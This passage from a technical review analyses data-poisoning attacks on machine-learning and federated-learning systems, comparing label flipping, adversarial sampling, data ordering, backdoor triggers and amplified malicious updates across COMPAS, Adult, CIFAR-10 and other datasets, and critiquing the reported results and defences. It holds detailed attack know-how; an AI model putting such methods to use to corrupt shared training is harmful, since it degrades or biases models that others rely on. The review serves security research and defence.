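| COMPAS | Random records, flipped labels | 94.0%, gap 23 | 90.8%, gap 7 | 84.4%, gap 10 |
| Adult | None | 94.3%, gap 7 | 93.8%, gap 4 | 92.7%, gap 3 |
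| Adult | Chosen records, true labels | 94.0%, gap 6 | 92.2%, gap 7 | 90.1%, gap 19 |
| Adult | Chosen records and labels | 89.3%, gap 6 | 80.9%, gap 9 | 81.1%, gap 9 |
| Adult | Random records, flipped labels | 93.3%, gap 8 | 89.2%, gap 24 | 88.2%, gap 24 |

Without a constraint, adversarial sampling reduced accuracy on COMPAS by 6.1 points, about two thirds as much as adversarial labelling did. On Adult, sampling reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 5.0 for labelling.

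Part of the difference probably comes from how Chang and colleagues prepared the data. Because a model trained on the original COMPAS records is right only 66.6% of the time, they moved the 40% of records with the highest loss from the clean training and test data to the attacker's pool, where these records make up 80% of the candidates. Many of them belong to people who did the opposite of what their history suggests. Their labels are true, but a model trained on them learns a rule that is wrong for almost everyone in the test data. The COMPAS result therefore probably overstates the harm that true labels would do if the clean data also included such people. On Adult, Chang and colleagues moved only 10% of the records, which make up about 18% of the pool.

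This preparation would also explain why random label flipping had so little effect on COMPAS. Flipping the label of an atypical record usually gives it the label that its features suggest. Chang and colleagues write that their sampling attack lowers accuracy more than random label flipping does, but their figures show this only for COMPAS. On Adult, random flipping lowered accuracy more.

Which records the attacker adds matters more than how difficult they are. When the attacker added randomly chosen high-loss records to COMPAS, the unconstrained model still reached 94.2%.

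### Why small groups give an attacker leverage

Fairness constraints made the models much easier to attack. With a fairness limit of 1 point, adversarial sampling on COMPAS cut accuracy from 93.5% to 73.1% and raised the fairness gap on test data from 6 points to 37. The constrained model was less fair after the attack than an attacked model with no constraint.

The cause is the size of the smallest subgroup. The clean COMPAS training set has about 2,111 records, and only about 152 of them (7.2%) belong to people in the smaller group with the positive label. The attacker adds about 211 records, and Chang and colleagues found that most of them fall in this subgroup. If all 211 did, they would make up 58% of the enlarged subgroup.

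A model without a constraint can misclassify all 211 of these records and lose only 9% of its training accuracy, and the unconstrained models did get almost all of them wrong. A model constrained by equalized odds cannot do this, because the constraint compares error rates within subgroups and gives a small subgroup as much weight as a large one. Misclassifying all the added records would produce an error rate of at least 58% in the smallest subgroup. The model must then either fit the attacker's records or make more mistakes on the larger group until the error rates match.

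With a limit of 1 point, the models got about 20% of the attacker's records right, and about 40% when the attacker added twice as many records. In these models the larger group lost more accuracy than the smaller one, whereas in the unconstrained model the smaller group lost more.

The test data do not contain the attacker's records, so a model with balanced errors on the poisoned training data has unbalanced errors on the test data. A stricter constraint widened the error gap on the test data. Under adversarial sampling, the gap was 29 points with a limit of 10 points, 37 with a limit of 1 and 53 with a limit of 0.

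A small gap can also mean that the model has stopped working. On Adult, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 81% of the time and has an equalized odds gap of zero. The constrained models under adversarial labelling were close to this, with about 81% accuracy and a gap of 9 points. Under another version of the labelling attack, the model with the zero limit had 84.6% accuracy and a gap of 34 points.

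### Other centralised attacks on fairness

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, describe a newer attack that relies on labels. The attacker adds records whose label always matches the group: the favourable outcome for the advantaged group and the unfavourable one for the other. Chan and Tong prove that enough of these records make a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as separate evidence, predict the outcome from the group alone. The equalized odds gap is then 100 points. The proof depends on the ratio

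$$\frac{P(S = s \mid Y = s)}{P(S = s \mid Y = 1 - s)}$$

where $S$ is the group and $Y$ the label, both coded as 0 or 1. The ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds records.

This argument also works without false labels. An attacker could add only true records in which group and outcome match, just as the client in the first section kept only red vans and yellow SUVs. The ratio would still grow without limit, and the resulting model would be the same if every feature value occurred among the added records of each group. False labels let the attacker give its records random features, which cancels the other evidence and probably reduces the number of records it needs, though the theorem does not give that number.

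*On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) gives another rough comparison. Poisoning raised the equalized odds gap from 19.1 to 65.2 points, and unbalancing the training sample raised it from 19.1 to 47.2. These results come from separate demonstrations of a method for repairing data, so the amount of tampering may differ between them.

### What may not carry over to federated learning

Plain FedAvg has no fairness constraint, so the results for unconstrained models apply better to it. The larger effects are relevant only to federated systems that enforce fairness between groups.

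A malicious client also knows much less than Chang and colleagues' attacker. Without the other clients' data, it cannot calculate how a record would change the gap across all clients. *EAB-FL* (2024) reports this problem with two centralised fairness attacks that it adapted to federated learning. The malicious clients could not measure how each record affected the global model, so the attacks mainly made the model less fair on those clients' own data.

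Other differences could make the attack stronger or weaker. A 9.1% share of the data corresponds to one of eleven equal-sized clients, but drift during local training can give that client more influence than its share. However, a large neural network may be able to memorise the attacker's records without changing its predictions for anyone else.

### Label flipping in federated learning

The standard federated experiment on label flipping dates from 2020. Tolpegin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, at random among 50 clients, so the honest data were IID. Training lasted 200 rounds with five clients in each. Between 2% and 50% of the clients were malicious and relabelled all their images of one class as another. When the malicious clients labelled dogs as cats, the model's recall for dogs fell as follows:

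| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall lost (points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

With 40% malicious clients, the model no longer recognised any dogs. Dogs are a tenth of the test images, so this alone would lower overall accuracy by 6.9 points. Accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, so the model must have improved on other classes, most likely cats, since a model that labels every dog as a cat also misses fewer cats. With 10% malicious clients, recall for the target class rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points in the CIFAR-10 tests, and the other eight classes together changed by at most 0.34 points.

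The attack's effect also depended on its timing. The model recovered almost completely when the attack stopped after 75 rounds. If the attack instead began at that point, final recall for the source class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST when the last round included a malicious client than when it did not.

Newer experiments show that the damage grows quickly as false labels approach a majority. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients holding moderately non-IID data. The malicious clients swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs. Undefended FedAvg reached 74.3% accuracy with 10% malicious clients, 61.0% with 30% and 44.2% with 40%. When 40% of the clients were malicious but each flipped only half its labels, accuracy was still 71.9%.

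Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) found in *Federated Art Chase* that the share of malicious clients can be a poor predictor of the harm. They started with a network that already recognised ten kinds of sketches with 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients with non-IID data then trained only its last layer, and the malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts.

| Malicious clients | Share of all training data | Share of circles relabelled | Circles classified as donuts |
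|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Five malicious clients had no effect because they held few circles, while three that held most of the circles did some damage. Each row comes from a single run of 50 rounds, and the error was still rising at the end of the run with three malicious clients. The pattern fits the calculation for classes that barely overlap, where false labels change nothing until they outnumber the true ones.

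A distribution attack by the same three clients would probably have done less harm, because withholding their circles would have left about a third of the circles, all correctly labeled. Perifanis and Pavlidis did not test this.

### False labels combined with oversampling

An attacker can also flip labels and change the proportions of its data at the same time. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies this combination in models that generate images. A conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images of a requested class that resemble its training data. In one test, malicious clients relabelled all their cat images as dogs and gave each relabelled image five times the normal weight in training, which amounts to including it five times.

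Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of malicious clients, $r$ the weight of each relabelled image, and $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ the shares of the source class (cats) and the target class (dogs) in the honest data. The images labelled as dogs then follow a mixture of the true distributions of dogs, $P_t$, and cats, $P_s$:

$$\tilde{P}_t = (1-\beta)P_t + \beta P_s, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha r \Pi_s}{\Pi_t + \alpha r \Pi_s}$$

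Shah and Ghosh call $\beta$ the poisoning strength. If the two classes are equally common and 5 of 50 clients are malicious, $\beta$ is 0.09 with plain label flipping and 0.33 with fivefold oversampling.

They measure the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For small $\beta$ they prove that

$$KL(P_s \| \tilde{P}_t) \approx KL(P_s \| P_t) - \beta\,\chi^2, \qquad KL(P_t \| \tilde{P}_t) \approx \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\chi^2$$

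where $\chi^2$ is another measure of how much real cats and dogs differ. The first formula describes the damage: the generated dogs become more like cats in proportion to $\beta$. The second describes how far they depart from real dogs, which a defender might check, and this grows only with the square of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the second change is a twentieth of the first. As with average error in the two-class calculation, the divergence from real dogs is at its minimum without an attack.

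The experiments support the first formula better than the second. Shah and Ghosh tested FEMNIST and MNIST, two sets of handwritten characters, and CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST with oversampling, the divergence from the source class fell from 221 to 201 at $\beta = 0.33$ and to 109 at $\beta = 0.83$. According to the formulas, a fall of 20 at $\beta = 0.33$ should come with a rise of about 3 in the divergence from the true target class, but the measured rise was 33. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.67 should have quadrupled this divergence, but it rose only to 41. The formulas are approximations for small $\beta$, but plain label flipping produced a divergence of 40 even at $\beta = 0.09$.

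The measurements of image quality are better evidence that the attack is hard to notice. Shah and Ghosh used the Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower values are better. On CIFAR-10, with 5 of 50 clients malicious and fivefold oversampling, the score rose from 52.6 to 52.9 across all classes and from 58.4 to 84.1 for the target class. A defender would probably miss the attack by looking only at overall quality, but could find it by checking each class.

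In this model, oversampling only amplifies the effect of the false labels, and the study does not show that it is harmful by itself. If the labels stay correct, no cats enter the dog class, so $\beta$ is zero however often the client repeats its cats. A conditional generator learns what each class looks like, regardless of the class proportions.

### Comparison of the two attacks

Only Chang and colleagues tested both attacks with the same data, model and attacker. The table marks their results as direct comparisons. Most of the table's information about federated learning is inferred from theory or from experiments on label flipping alone.

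| Trait | Distribution attack | Label flipping | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which examples the client trains on, or how often | The labels, and with them the class counts | Definition |
| Knowledge needed | None about other clients to drop a class or group; a model that scores examples to pick difficult ones | Only which classes to confuse | Tolpegin and colleagues for flipping; inference for distribution attacks |
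| Accuracy lost, no fairness constraint | 6.1 points on COMPAS, 0.3 on Adult | 8.9 points on COMPAS, 5.0 on Adult | Direct comparison, centralised |
| Equalized odds gap, no fairness constraint | From 21 to 26 points on COMPAS, from 7 to 6 on Adult | From 21 to 28 points on COMPAS, from 7 to 6 on Adult | Direct comparison, centralised |
| Conditions for large harm in federated learning | Overlapping classes, small groups, or a client that holds most examples of some kind | False labels close to or above half of a class | Inference for distribution attacks; separate experiments for flipping |
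| Traces in the update | Similar to those of an honest client with unusual data | Unusual changes in the output-layer parameters for the source class | Inference for distribution attacks; measured for flipping with IID data |
| Check of accuracy by class and group on trusted data | Could reveal the harm, but not which client caused it | Same | Inference |
| Check of a client's accuracy against its class mix | Would miss skewed class proportions; might catch difficult examples | Catches flipped labels if the client reports honestly and the data are not too skewed | Inference for distribution attacks; Rahman and colleagues for flipping |

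In the last check, each client reports how well the global model predicts its local labels, and the server compares this with the accuracy expected for that client's mix of classes. A client with flipped labels reports more errors than expected, but a client with nine vans for every SUV does not, because the server accounts for class proportions. If that client has picked the hardest vans, however, the model will do worse on them than on other clients' vans, and an honest report would show this.

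## Experiments that measure accuracy

Few federated learning experiments use correctly labelled data to lower accuracy. The main example is BadSampler, an attack by Liu and colleagues in which malicious clients train on difficult examples. It builds on attacks that change only the order in which the model trains on the data.

### Changing only the order

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary centralised training in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. The attacker controls the software that feeds data to the model but cannot alter any example. The attacker trains a separate small model on the same data, uses it to estimate the loss on each example, and then sorts the data, for instance from low loss to high.

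Order matters because the model changes from one batch to the next. After one pass through $N$ batches with learning rate $\eta$ (the size of each step), the parameters are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j\, \nabla L_k$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$, with all derivatives taken at the starting point $\theta_1$. The single sum is the same in any order. The double sum pairs each batch with the ones before it, so an attacker who controls the order can use it to push the model off course.

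The table shows test accuracy for the four sorting orders that Shumailov and colleagues tried. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and AGNews contains news articles.

| Dataset | No attack | Whole batches reordered | Examples sorted, then batched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

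Reordering whole batches had no effect on the news model's accuracy, but sorting individual examples greatly reduced accuracy in almost every experiment. Sorting can fill one batch with easy images and the next with hard ones, so every batch is badly skewed even though the whole dataset is not. The image results in the last column are the best the models reached at any point, and they come from the first pass through the data, when the attacker was still collecting it. Once the sorting began, the models did little better than guessing.

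The attacker could even install a backdoor without any false labels, by searching for genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with a trigger and a false label. On CIFAR-10 the trigger worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if it could not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned images. So well-chosen true examples can imitate false ones in practice as well as in theory. However, this attacker could choose from the whole dataset and controlled every batch, whereas a malicious client has only its own data and the server averages its update with those of other clients.

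### Selecting difficult examples

BadSampler applies this idea to federated learning, but the client also chooses which examples to use. The attack relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. A malicious client receives a global model that handles ordinary images well and trains it on unusual ones. The training loss falls, as it would for an honest client, because the model is learning the images it is trained on. But this training also changes parameters the model needs for ordinary images, and the training data contains too few of those images to prevent this. The model becomes less accurate on images it is not training on, and some of this loss of accuracy carries over into the average.

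Liu and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the examples. One of them, top-κ sampling, uses the attacker's separate model to rank the examples by difficulty and keeps enough of the hardest to fill κ batches. With κ = 2 and 32 images per batch, the client trains on 64 images. It would hold about 480 if 100 clients shared the 48,000 CIFAR-10 training images equally.

Meta-sampling instead learns which level of difficulty does the most harm. It describes the state of training with ten numbers: the shares of training examples in each of five ranges of error, and the same for a set of validation examples. From these it picks a target error $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The client then draws each example with a probability proportional to

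$$e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

where $\ell$ is the example's error and $\sigma = 0.2$. If $\mu$ is 0.8, the client draws an example with an error of 0.8 about 90 times as often as one with an error of 0.2. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the choice of $\mu$, and its reward is the rise in the validation loss of the attacker's own model.

An earlier attack also used difficult examples, but with false labels. *FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) targeted federated recommender systems, which learn from the items each user chose. A malicious client trains on the items closest to its user's tastes as if the user had passed them over, and on the items furthest from those tastes as if the user had chosen them. Any damage may therefore come from the false preferences rather than the selection of difficult examples.

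In the main BadSampler experiment, 10 of 100 clients were malicious. In each of 250 rounds, the server picked 10 clients and combined their models with FedAvg. A round included one malicious client on average, and about a third of the rounds included none. The first row of the table gives the test accuracy without an attack, and the other rows show by how many percentage points each attack reduced it.

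| Attack | Logistic regression, Fashion-MNIST | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 85.1% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Label flipping | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Data ordering | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Local model poisoning | 9.4 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| BadSampler, Top-κ | 9.2 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| BadSampler, meta-sampling | 13.0 | 19.3 | 10.4 |

With 5 malicious clients instead of 10, BadSampler still reduced the small network's accuracy by 7.3 points under Top-κ and 8.6 under meta-sampling. The attacker's own model did not need to resemble the global model closely, as accuracy fell by between 14.9 and 19.3 points with three different choices of attacker model.

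Local model poisoning reduced accuracy less than BadSampler did on CIFAR-10. Since model poisoning can reproduce the effect of any altered data, this ranking reflects only the attacks that Liu and colleagues chose.

They also tested robust aggregation, meaning server rules that discard or limit unusual updates. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server computes on a small clean dataset. The table shows the accuracy points the small network lost, calculated from the reported accuracies because some printed differences are wrong.

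| Server rule | Label flipping | Data ordering | Top-κ | Meta-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1.9 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.2 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| Krum | 0.1 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| FLTrust | 0.1 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

The robust rules removed at least about half of BadSampler's damage and nearly all of the damage from label flipping. Three methods for detecting malicious clients left accuracy losses of 6.9 to 12.9 points.

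### How much of the damage comes from the selection

BadSampler reduced the small network's accuracy about ten times as much as label flipping did, but this is not a fair comparison between attacks that keep true labels and attacks that use false ones. The label flippers relabelled a single class, which makes up a tenth of the test images. Even if the model had misclassified every image in that class, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 6 points. BadSampler can reduce accuracy on every class at once, so a fairer comparison would flip labels in every class, as Rahman and colleagues' malicious clients did.

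Data ordering is a more useful comparison, because it changes neither the labels nor the examples. It lowered the small network's accuracy by 3.7 points, while BadSampler lowered it by 18.2 and 19.3. Most of BadSampler's effect probably comes from which examples the client uses rather than their order. The formula suggests why order matters less here than in centralised training. Its order-dependent term has an extra factor of $\eta$, which was 0.001 in these experiments and 0.1 in the CIFAR-100 experiment of Shumailov and colleagues. A client also takes only about 75 steps per round.

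Top-κ gives the client harder images, but it also makes the client train on far fewer of them, over and over. The damage fell from 18.2 points to 13.8 when the client used its 128 hardest images instead of 64, and to 10.2 when it used 256. A larger selection is easier on average and less repetitive, so either difference could explain why the damage fell. Liu and colleagues did not test a client that trains on 64 random images, which would have separated the two effects. They also did not hold the class proportions fixed, so some of the harm may come from a skewed mix of classes.

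Training accuracy also fell. For the small network, it dropped from 63.7% to 43.6% under Top-κ and to 49.2% under meta-sampling. If the attack made the model forget everything except its training data, training accuracy should fall less than test accuracy. This happened with meta-sampling, where the gap between the two widened from 4.6 points to 9.4. Under Top-κ the gap narrowed to 2.7 points, so that model did worse on training and test data alike. The other two models showed the same pattern.

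Liu and colleagues also compared the directions of the clients' gradients to show that malicious clients resemble honest ones. They used the cosine distance, $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between two gradients. It averaged 1.12 between honest clients and 0.89 between honest and malicious clients under meta-sampling. By this formula, smaller values mean more similar gradients, so honest clients were on average more similar to malicious clients than to one another. But Liu and colleagues treat larger values as more similar, which makes the result difficult to interpret.

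The losses are surprisingly large. In the two-class calculation, an attacker with a tenth of the weight lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points. Drift during local training can do more damage than that calculation allows for, and difficult examples may do more damage than skewed classes. But Liu and colleagues define accuracy under attack as the highest accuracy the global model reaches in any round. Even the best round was therefore 19 points below normal, although many rounds had no malicious client.

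The tables also contain errors. One row of results for the small network with non-IID data is identical to a row for ResNet-18 at a different value of α. The exact losses therefore need confirmation, and there does not seem to be an independent replication.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a benchmark of 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences, but none of the attacks works only by changing which examples a client trains on. The closest is the mimic attack, in which malicious clients copy the update of one honest client. This has the same effect on the average as training the malicious clients on the honest client's data. It over-represents that client's distribution without using false labels, although Zhang, Liu and colleagues class it as model poisoning.

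### The class mix of a backdoor attacker's data

Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, varied the class proportions of the malicious data directly, but as part of a backdoor attack. The malicious clients added a trigger to some examples and relabelled them as a target class. The study measured the attack success rate, which is the share of test examples with the trigger that the model assigned to the target class, excluding examples that truly belonged to that class.

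The experiments used three datasets: CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, FEMNIST (handwritten characters) with 179, and Sent140 (positive and negative tweets) with 50. Half the clients in each round were malicious, compared with a tenth in the BadSampler experiment. The malicious clients put the trigger on half of each batch.

Zawad and colleagues held the honest data fixed and tried 25 class distributions for the malicious data. The attack's success rate varied widely among them. They then varied the number of malicious clients and the total number of poisoned examples. Increasing either did not reliably make the attack more successful, and two other backdoor attacks gave the same result on the image datasets. They conclude that the distribution of the malicious data matters more than the number of attackers.

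They measured how far the malicious data were from the overall training data with the chi-squared distance:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{c} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Here $c$ is the number of classes, $E_i$ is the frequency of class $i$ in the overall training data and $O_i$ is its frequency in the malicious data, both written as proportions. The distance is 0 when the two distributions match. With ten equally common classes, malicious data split equally among five of them has a distance of 1, and malicious data from a single class has a distance of 9.

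The attack worked better when this distance was small. An attack with a closer distribution could beat one with more poisoned examples, probably because the model must learn to react to the trigger on every kind of image. If the attacker's images are all ships and trucks, the model may learn to react to the trigger on a ship but not on a cat.

A server could exploit this by hiding the overall class distribution or publishing a false one. When attackers copied a false distribution at a distance of about 0.8 from the true one, their average success rate fell from about 0.8 to 0.46. An appendix to *Curse or Redemption?* gives success rates for false distributions at several distances:

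| Dataset | 0 (true distribution) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 91% | 45% | 33% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 33% | 23% | 18% |
| Sent140 | 100% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Both sets of figures show a large drop, but they probably come from different experiments, because these rates are well below 0.46 at the larger distances.

The attackers used the same kind of trigger and false labels at every distance, so the table shows how the class mix affects a backdoor, but not that the class mix can do harm by itself. An attacker with correct labels, no trigger and a distance of 0 would be an honest client with typical data. The backdoor attackers did best by staying close to the overall distribution, whereas an attack that only alters the distribution has to move away from it to have any effect.

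The order of the examples mattered here too. On FEMNIST, attackers did better when they put the poisoned examples in the last five of ten batches than when they spread the same number over all ten. Poisoning only the last batch worked about as well as poisoning the last five, with a fifth as many poisoned examples. Less training follows the later batches, so less of their effect is undone before the client sends its update.

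When malicious clients amplified their weights by a factor of 5 or 10, the attack's success rate rose only slightly and the model's accuracy fell. Half the clients in each round were malicious, so the honest updates did not dilute the attack much even without amplification.

Zawad and colleagues also checked whether the server could recognise the attackers. They calculated the cosine similarity between the last layer of each client's model and that of the previous global model. As the honest clients' data became more heterogeneous, their models' similarity fell and could drop below that of the malicious clients' models. A server that rejected the least similar models would then reject honest clients. But the large number of attackers may have increased this overlap, because the previous global model already contained their earlier updates. The attackers also poisoned only their last batch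 in this test.

Two defences lowered the attack's success rate. In the first, the server kept a balanced dataset a tenth the size of the full training set and trained each client's model further on it before averaging the models. The success rate fell from 76% to 26% on CIFAR-10 and from 96% to 21% on FEMNIST. The second defence made clients wait before the server could pick them again. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 83% with a wait of 10 rounds and 23% with a wait of 20. However, a server that picks 20 of 200 clients per round has used every client after 10 rounds, so the longer wait is possible only if some rounds use fewer clients. This may explain part of the drop.

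### More malicious clients or more poison per client

Soubih, Lahmer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Federated Learning*, compared the effects of the number of malicious clients and the amount of poisoned data each one holds. Their attack was label flipping, so the study is only indirect evidence about distribution attacks. They trained a network to recognise eight types of blood cell in BloodMNIST, a set of small medical images. The server picked five of the 50 clients in each of 100 rounds.

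In one series of runs, 30% of the clients were malicious and the share of poisoned examples in their data rose from 0 to 80%. In the other, this share stayed at 80% and the proportion of malicious clients rose from 0 to 50%. Soubih and colleagues found that adding malicious clients lowered accuracy more than raising the share of poisoned examples in each one's data.

The comparison is uneven, though. If clients hold equal amounts of data, the runs that increased the poison per client reached 24% poisoned data overall, while the runs that increased the number of malicious clients reached 40%. A better test would keep the overall share the same, for example by comparing runs that poison 80% of the data on 10% of clients with runs that poison 27% of the data on 30% of clients. Both poison about 8% of the data overall.

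The number of malicious clients should still matter, because it affects how often they form a majority. With five clients per round, they do so in 0.5% of rounds if they make up 10% of all clients, 15% of rounds at 30%, and half of all rounds at 50%. Adding more poison to the same clients' data does not change these odds. In a distribution attack, too, five clients that have dropped a class will probably do more harm than one, because in some rounds they will outnumber the honest clients.

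In a Sybil attack, one attacker creates many fake clients. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that raising the share of malicious clients had a more immediate effect than letting each one create more fake clients, because each real client brings new data. But the share rose from 4% to 40%, while the number of fake clients per attacker rose only from five to nine. Overall accuracy fell modestly in both cases.

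### Attacks when honest clients differ

Experiments disagree about whether non-IID data make poisoning more harmful. Zawad and colleagues measured heterogeneity with an index based on the largest number of classes a client may hold, $c$, out of $C$ in the dataset:

$$HI = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C-1}$$

The heterogeneity index is 0 when clients can hold every class and 1 when each holds only one. As the index rose, the backdoor's typical success rate fell and varied more from run to run. Zawad and colleagues suggest that honest clients with skewed data learn the features of their own classes so strongly that these features outweigh the trigger. Putting the trigger in the last batch made the attack less sensitive to heterogeneity.

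By contrast, *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) found that its attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded more often with non-IID data (α = 0.5) than with IID data. The average success rate over ten target classes was 4.86% higher and reached 93.7%. Training was also less stable with non-IID data, which may have made the model easier to attack. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) likewise describes non-IID data as a source of new weaknesses. However, its attackers share a model that already contains the backdoor, so the attack is a form of model poisoning.

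Soubih and colleagues report that accuracy under a label-flipping attack fell sharply as the data became more heterogeneous, especially at α = 0.1. Accuracy without an attack also falls as α shrinks, so the malicious clients cause only part of this decline. FedNova, a variant of FedAvg that adjusts each client's influence for the amount of local training it does, was more accurate than FedAvg with and without the attack.

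BadSampler is the only one of these attacks that uses correct labels. Its meta-sampling reduced the small network's accuracy less with non-IID data than with IID data (12.0 points against 19.3) but reduced ResNet-18's accuracy more (13.9 points against 10.4). Without any attack, ResNet-18 reached only 34.2% accuracy on the non-IID data, half its accuracy on IID data, so the differences between clients' data reduced its accuracy more than the attack did.

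## Experiments that measure bias

Federated experiments on bias use correctly labelled data more often than experiments on accuracy do, but they usually manipulate more than the data. Some attackers amplify their updates, and others change their clients' training objective, so it is hard to tell how much of the bias comes from the data.

### Training only on the favoured classes

In the attack by Rance and Svoboda, the malicious client trains one copy of the global model only on the classes it wants to favour, airplanes and automobiles, and a second copy on ordinary data, to predict the honest updates. Let $m$ be the resulting change in the first copy's parameters and $u$ the change in the second's. If the client simply sent $m$, FedAvg would change the global model by

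$$\frac{n_0}{n}\,m + \left(1 - \frac{n_0}{n}\right)u$$

where $n_0/n$ is the client's weight. With ten equal clients, this is only a tenth of the way from the honest update to the attacker's. To move the global model all the way to $m$, the client has to send

$$v = u + \frac{n}{n_0}\,(m - u)$$

The attacker therefore multiplies its difference from the honest clients by 10, or by 30 if there are thirty clients. The prediction matters because when the global model loses accuracy on ships, the honest clients' next updates restore it, and the attacker has to cancel this effect. A backdoor attacker can often skip this step because the honest updates are close to zero once the model has converged.

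Without amplification, the altered data would have only a weak effect. If one client in ten trains only on airplanes and automobiles, each of these classes rises from 10% to 14% of the pooled data and each of the others falls to 9%. If it is one client in thirty, the shares are 11.3% and 9.7%. A network trained on data this mildly unbalanced would normally still recognise all ten classes, although drift during local training could add to the harm.

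Rance and Svoboda trained a ResNet-50, a large image network, with one malicious client among 3, 10 or 30. The honest clients' data were IID, and every client took part in every round. The attack began in the first round or after 80 rounds of normal training. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Clients | Attack | Favoured classes | Other classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 92.5 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
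| 3 | From round 80 | 93.4 | 0.3 | 18.9 |
| 3 | From the start | 89.7 | 0.1 | 17.9 |
| 10 | None | 94.4 | 90.2 | 91.0 |
| 10 | From round 80 | 91.6 | 0.7 | 18.9 |
| 10 | From the start | 78.3 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 30 | None | 91.3 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| 30 | From round 80 | 87.1 | 0.1 | 17.5 |
| 30 | From the start | 84.0 | 0.1 | 16.9 |

The attack made the model useless for eight of the ten classes but rarely improved accuracy on the two it favoured, airplanes and automobiles. With 10 or 30 clients, accuracy on those two also fell. Rance and Svoboda therefore describe the attack as mainly a denial of service, and note that an attacker who only wanted a good model for the favoured data could train one alone. The attacker benefits only if its competitors depend on the shared model.

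The number of clients made little difference, although the attacker's weight fell from a third to a thirtieth. This matches the formula, in which the amplification grows as the weight shrinks. Rance and Svoboda did not test a client that sends $m$ unchanged, which would have shown the effect of the one-sided data alone.

### Census records, Reddit comments and uneven clients

In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda (2025) extended the attack to other kinds of data. They also proved that the honest clients' average becomes easier to predict as clients hold more data and train on larger batches. The proof covers only strongly convex problems, which have a single best solution, so it does not apply to neural networks.

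The experiments covered three tasks, with IID data and the attacker present in every round. On the Adult census records, the attacker tried to make income predictions worse for women. On CIFAR-10, it again favoured airplanes and automobiles. On Reddit comments, where the model predicts the next word, it tried to reduce accuracy after the word "I". The first two tasks had ten clients, while the Reddit task had 10,000, of which 100 took part in each round. The figures are medians of three runs without a defence.

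| Task | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Increase in accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 84.8% | 81.6% | 53 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 17.9% | 85 points |
| Reddit | 18.1% | 4.5% | 119 points |

The census result is the most worrying, because a server that checked only overall accuracy could easily miss a 3.2-point loss. But the two census figures are hard to reconcile. About a third of the people in the Adult dataset are women. If the accuracy gap between all men and all women grew by 53 points while overall accuracy fell by 3.2, accuracy must have fallen by about 39 points for women and risen by about 15 for men. Training only on men's records would not normally improve predictions for men that much, so the gap may have been measured on a narrower set of records.

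The Reddit figure is also doubtful. An accuracy gap can grow by more than 100 points only if it changes direction. Here, the model would afterwards need to be at least 19% accurate on the favoured words, which make up most of the text, but its overall accuracy was 4.5%. The CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with one another and with the earlier experiment.

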